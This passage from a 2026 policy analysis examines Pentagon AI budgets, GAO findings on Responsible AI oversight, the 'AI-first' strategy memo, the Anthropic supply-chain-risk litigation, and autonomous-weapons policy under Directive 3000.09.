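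Congress could write a more detailed reconciliation law, but the Pentagon has said it values the flexibility. Jules Hurst, then the department's acting comptroller, told reporters in April that mandatory money suited one-time increases and gave DOD more freedom over when to commit the funds.

The DAWG request is also a good test of CRS's old idea of a separate AI line. The group already has its own program element, but the Pentagon wants to put $53.6 billion into that single line. According to the Department of War, the money would pay for these things:

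- $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems
- $14.4 billion for defenses against enemy drones
- $13.5 billion for logistics, including leased sites and thousands of modular containers
- $4.5 billion for the software and controls that let autonomous systems work together
- $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises and other support

Only the $4.5 billion is clearly for the kind of software CRS was trying to track. Even if a separate budget line showed who gets the money, Congress would still need a breakdown like this to see what the money buys.

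The AI Arsenal's money, by contrast, is spread over three budget lines. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs DOD networks, would receive $12.3 billion for operations and $4.2 billion for equipment. The other $29.5 billion is in a general line for the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD) called "Major Equipment, OSD". None of this is research money, so a program element for AI research would not include it.

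CRS gives the Arsenal's size as $29.5 billion. That figure excludes $12.3 billion for operations because the report doesn't cover operations money, but it also leaves out $4.2 billion for equipment. Someone who relied on CRS alone could therefore underestimate the Arsenal's size by about a third.

### Project counts

CRS's counts of AI projects have similar problems and were out of date when published. In 2020 CRS wrote that DOD reportedly had over 600 active AI projects, citing an August 2019 interview. Sayler's 2024 figure of over 685 came from a February 2022 GAO report.

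By February 2026, DOD components had reported 378 AI "use cases", according to GAO, which defines a use case as a specific scenario where someone employs AI. Several projects can serve one use, one project can have several uses, and a project still in the laboratory may have none, so this count doesn't mean that DOD dropped almost half of its projects.

### Whether more money is the answer

The experts in the 2020 edition who warned of an "innovation deficit" wanted more money even though DOD had already increased its AI budgets. The JAIC had $1.75 billion over six years, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was investing $2 billion over several years in more than 20 AI programs.

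The White House budget office's view was closer to that of the critics, who wanted the military to rely on commercial research. In 2018 the office told DOD to use private technology that the department could easily adapt "rather than reinventing solutions in parallel".

Part of the disagreement is about how much work it takes to adapt a commercial product. This varies, so the case for relying on companies is much stronger for some uses than for others. CRS noted that aircraft maintenance software would probably need only small changes for military use. Self-driving vehicles are harder to adapt, because commercial ones rely on good maps and GPS, while a military vehicle may have to drive off-road where an enemy is jamming the signal.

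The FY2027 request combines the two approaches. The Pentagon would keep using commercial AI models but own much more of the computing infrastructure. It argues that buying separate clusters of AI chips as needs arise is inefficient and too expensive to sustain. That may be right, but a shared system this large also needs staff to run it.

The June 2026 brief from the Congressional Research Service raises the questions of whether DOD has enough infrastructure, cybersecurity and data governance for its AI plans, and what it would cost to test and monitor AI systems throughout their use. Another question is how DOD will recruit and keep AI specialists when private companies want the same people. Contractors could fill gaps quickly, but relying on them too heavily could leave DOD without the knowledge to run its own systems, and could raise questions about whether they are doing work that only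 government employees should do.

AI could reduce the work in some headquarters and support offices while creating new jobs in cyber defense, data management and algorithm monitoring. CRS therefore expects local changes in staffing before any change in the total size of the force. It asks how DOD measures AI's effect on productivity and staffing needs. DOD should have at least part of an answer, since the FY2022 NDAA required it to set performance objectives and metrics for its use of AI.

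### What Congress did with the FY2027 request

By early September 2026, Congress had worked mainly on the discretionary part of the request. The Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee approved their bills in June, and the House passed its version of the NDAA on July 22. All three bills would give the DAWG the $1.0 billion in discretionary money that the Pentagon requested, according to CRS. That amount is less than 2 percent of the Pentagon's total request for the group. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* presents it as an investment in transforming autonomous systems.

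The remaining $53.6 billion, like the $46.0 billion for the AI Arsenal, depends on a reconciliation bill. Defense One (2026) reported in August that the DAWG's funding could have one of the largest drops from the request. It quoted Senator Susan Collins, who had called the administration's reliance on reconciliation a "terrible risk". Some members of Congress supported using the procedure again, but Representative Ken Calvert, who chairs the House defense appropriations subcommittee, said he would put priority needs in the regular budget or a supplemental request. His Senate counterpart, Mitch McConnell, also preferred regular appropriations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*.

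Section 837 of the Senate committee's bill would also limit the DAWG's funds, along with the defense secretary's travel money, until DOD submitted reports that earlier defense policy acts had required. The limit would matter much less if it covered only the $1.0 billion in discretionary funds and a reconciliation law had provided the rest. As of September 3, when CRS last updated its account, Congress had passed neither the NDAA nor the defense appropriations act for FY2027.

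## Ethical principles, the 2026 strategy and the dispute over limits on use

The Pentagon's ethical rules for AI began with outside advice. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technology executives, academics and others who advise the secretary of defense, proposed principles for military AI. The secretary adopted five in February 2020:

- Responsible: people use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
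- Equitable: DOD takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand how a system works and can audit its methods, data and design.
- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and DOD tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that misbehaves.

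These five principles cover how DOD builds, tests and supervises its AI systems. They do not prohibit any particular use of AI, so even a fully autonomous weapon could in theory satisfy them.

In May 2021 the deputy secretary reaffirmed the principles and set six priorities for putting them into practice, an approach DOD calls Responsible AI. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of 2022 turned the priorities into 64 lines of effort and divided them among DOD's offices. According to GAO, DOD expected Responsible AI to make systems safer and also to speed up adoption, because people hesitate to use a system they don't trust.

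Congress gave DOD's ethical principles for AI some legal force in Section 1544 of the FY2024 NDAA, which calls for the department to fix AI that doesn't comply with them or stop using it. In the 2024 edition of *Emerging Military Technologies*, CRS suggested that Congress ask whether DOD's measures were enough to make it follow the principles.

### GAO's answer

GAO's October 2026 report suggests they are not. GAO surveyed 10 parts of DOD, including all five military services, and asked each about one AI use case, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). GAO cautions that such a small sample can't represent the whole department. But GAO's most serious findings come from the CDAO's own officials and records, so they don't depend on the sample.

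The Responsible AI Working Council, where DOD's components are supposed to solve problems together, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they ran into during those months. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter that sets its members' duties or how often they meet, so GAO thinks it could lapse again.

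The CDAO had also filled only three of its 10 authorized Responsible AI positions by February 2026, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials there told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the CDAO restructures after its move under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The council's lapse began months before the move, under the previous administration, so the move can't have caused it.

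By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete. The components had made more progress on formal oversight, and nine of the 10 had set up oversight bodies or taken steps toward them. But four said that no requirements for their chosen use case matched the Responsible AI tenets, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Uncertainty about monitoring is a problem for Section 1544, since DOD can't fix or stop noncompliant AI unless someone notices the noncompliance.

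DOD agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but it has been slow to act on similar advice before. GAO had earlier recommended that DOD set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. DOD partly agreed, said in 2024 that it would need more money, and had given GAO no further information by September 2025. This delay helps explain why GAO turned to Congress over its older recommendations.

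### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) issued its current AI strategy on January 9 as a six-page memo from Secretary Hegseth. The memo orders the department to become an "AI-first" force and sets up seven "pace-setting projects":

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies test new ways to fight with and against AI |
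| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking targets |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster and better AI simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Make deterrence more active, with results that DOD can interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Give three million personnel access to leading AI models |
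| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | Develop a standard way to build and deploy agents for office work |

Each project has a single leader, reports progress every month, and had six months to give its first demonstration.

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The obstacles he lists include data sharing, software authorization, contracting, hiring, and testing and certification. An office that refuses the CDAO's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days.

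A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Responsible AI rests mostly on memos and department policy, so the board appears able to waive much of the 2022 pathway, though not the duties that Congress wrote into law. DOD would also use testing to show that a system meets the department's "reliable" principle, so removing testing as a barrier could weaken that principle even if no one repeals it.

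The memo's section on Responsible AI leaves out the five principles. It rejects models with ideological "tuning" and requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Responsible AI had meant limits that DOD placed on itself, but Hegseth used the term to reject limits set by suppliers. He gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told the CDAO to align existing AI policy with the memo.

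The June 2026 brief from the Congressional Research Service doesn't name the 2026 strategy. It lists DOD's 2020, 2022 and 2023 strategies, although GAO recorded that the 2023 strategy had superseded the 2020 one. The brief describes DOD's plans for ethical AI with human oversight, but doesn't mention that the department's current strategy puts speed first.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) begins its account of the Anthropic dispute with the contracts DOD announced in July 2025, worth up to $200 million each, for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. US forces reportedly used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked the Pentagon about its use of Claude, and officials worried that the company might try to restrict them. CRS writes that "as a result" the Pentagon asked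 AI companies to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes". In the first version of the Insight, CRS had explicitly tied Anthropic's questions to the Maduro operation.

This sequence is wrong, or at least incomplete, because the dispute began before the Maduro operation, though the operation may have made it worse. In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, DOD told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists this among the undisputed facts.

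Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's AI models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though he said such weapons might one day be critical to national defense. Anthropic also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information on Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

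The Pentagon objected mainly to a private company deciding what its tools are safe to do. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a "veto power" over the department. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in the two uses, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He said mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department doesn't want "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement".

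Even if the Pentagon wants neither use, it can disagree with its supplier about what the two restrictions cover. The D.C. Circuit (2026) noted that they had recently disagreed over military uses that the department believed the existing policy allowed. Such disagreements are a real problem for a commander who needs to know in advance what a tool may do.

However, "lawful" allows more than it may seem to, because the Pentagon's limits on autonomous weapons are mostly department policy, which a secretary can change. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the department could then use Claude in ways its policy now restricts. Anthropic's restrictions would have stayed in the contract even if the policy changed.

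The restrictions were also weaker than either side made them sound. According to the California court, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how DOD used Claude. The restrictions therefore depended on DOD keeping its word, and it is hard to believe that the company could have shut off the model during an operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Designation would mark Anthropic as a danger to national security, whereas compelling it to supply Claude would imply that it was essential. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation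 and barred military contractors from doing business with the company. On March 6 the department's Chief Information Officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

### Two lawsuits under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two different laws to designate it.

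| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Also under challenge | Trump's order to all agencies; Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| Early ruling | March 26: injunction for Anthropic | April 8: no stay for Anthropic |
| Main decision | August 27: mostly for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

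CRS updated its Insight in April to say that the D.C. Circuit had denied Anthropic's motion for a stay, "thus undoing the lower court's injunction". The two orders show that the denial did not undo the injunction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the Section 3252 designation. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit only to suspend the Section 4713 designation, and that court's order does not mention the injunction. Appeals from the California court go to the Ninth Circuit, not the D.C. Circuit. The government was still appealing the injunction on April 24, more than two weeks after the denial, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al*.

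CRS was more accurate about the practical effect inside the Pentagon. The Section 4713 designation stayed in force, so the department could keep removing Claude. The injunction didn't require the department to use Anthropic's products either. But legislators who relied on the Insight would have thought that Trump's government-wide ban was back in force, when the California court was still blocking it.

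In August, Judge Rita Lin in California went much further, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process, and broken the law that Hegseth invoked. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By the time Lin ruled, the government had backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once the department deployed it. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's constitutional claims and some claims against other agencies, and agreed that the department may choose its own AI vendor.

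The D.C. Circuit reached a different conclusion in September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk under Section 4713. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws, but the judges disagree about how much deference the government's evidence deserves.

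Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

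### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Much of the Insight explains DOD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive distinguishes three kinds of system by what the human operator does:

- In a semi-autonomous weapon, a human is "in the loop": the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.
- In a human-supervised weapon, a human is "on the loop": the operator can watch the weapon engage targets and stop it.
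- In a fully autonomous weapon, the human is "out of the loop": once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention.

The directive allows all three. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but they can exercise that judgment before the weapon acts. For example, a commander might study an area, decide that the law of war and the rules of engagement permit an attack there, and launch a weapon that then finds its own targets without anyone approving them individually.

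The commander's decision to launch is a form of human involvement, so the Pentagon could keep Parnell's assurance and still field a weapon of the kind Anthropic refused to support. CRS notes that DOD is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model in autonomous weapons.

Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its use in operations. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 required Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so the rules CRS described in April may not last.

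### CRS's options and what Congress has done

The Insight's three options are to write the directive into law, require more notifications, or restrict funds. Making the directive law would stop a secretary from changing it by memo, but it wouldn't ban fully autonomous weapons, because the directive doesn't. It also wouldn't address surveillance, which the Insight mentions only as one of the two uses Anthropic refused. Restricting funds could cover both uses but would be harder to enforce, because the budget often doesn't list AI spending separately from the larger systems it belongs to.

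Congress has so far preferred to require notifications. The FY2024 NDAA requires DOD to tell the defense committees within 30 days when it changes the directive, and the FY2025 act requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Section 1061 of the FY2026 act also requires DOD to report any waiver within 30 days, including the reason and expected duration. The Insight covers the first two requirements but not the third, which had been law for four months when CRS updated the text.

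The Insight also claims that Congress "has not legislated on the department's use of AI models", but another Congressional Research Service brief, published two weeks earlier, had described a law that does. Section 1533 of the FY2026 NDAA requires a team to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance, testing, security and compliance with the ethical principles. Section 1532 bans DOD from using DeepSeek and certain other foreign AI systems, with some exceptions. Neither section settles whether a vendor may restrict military uses, but a legislator could easily take the Insight to mean that Congress had no existing law to build on.

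Section 1533 is a slow response to the problems GAO found, since its framework isn't due until June 2027 and DOD has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year, which could exclude a powerful model that only a small unit uses. The CDAO leads the team, though it has struggled to staff its existing Responsible AI duties.

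Section 1535, which requires DOD to set up the AI Futures Steering Committee, calls for ethical and technical guardrails that preserve appropriate human decision-making as AI advances. The committee has no budget or staff of its own and has to meet only once every three months. As of June 30, 2026, no public information showed whether DOD had met the April 1 deadline for setting it up.

Both chambers' FY2027 bills would go further on autonomous weapons. The House bill would give DOD a year to update its policy and would require procedures to identify which commanders or operators authorize, supervise and stop the use of force. The Senate committee's bill would write a much more detailed policy into law and keep the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Senate bill is closer to CRS's first option, but it leaves unclear whether the deputy secretary could still waive the reviews.

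The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22, with an unrelated elections bill attached, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In the Senate, a vote to begin considering the committee's bill had failed eight days earlier, with 50 of the 60 votes needed.
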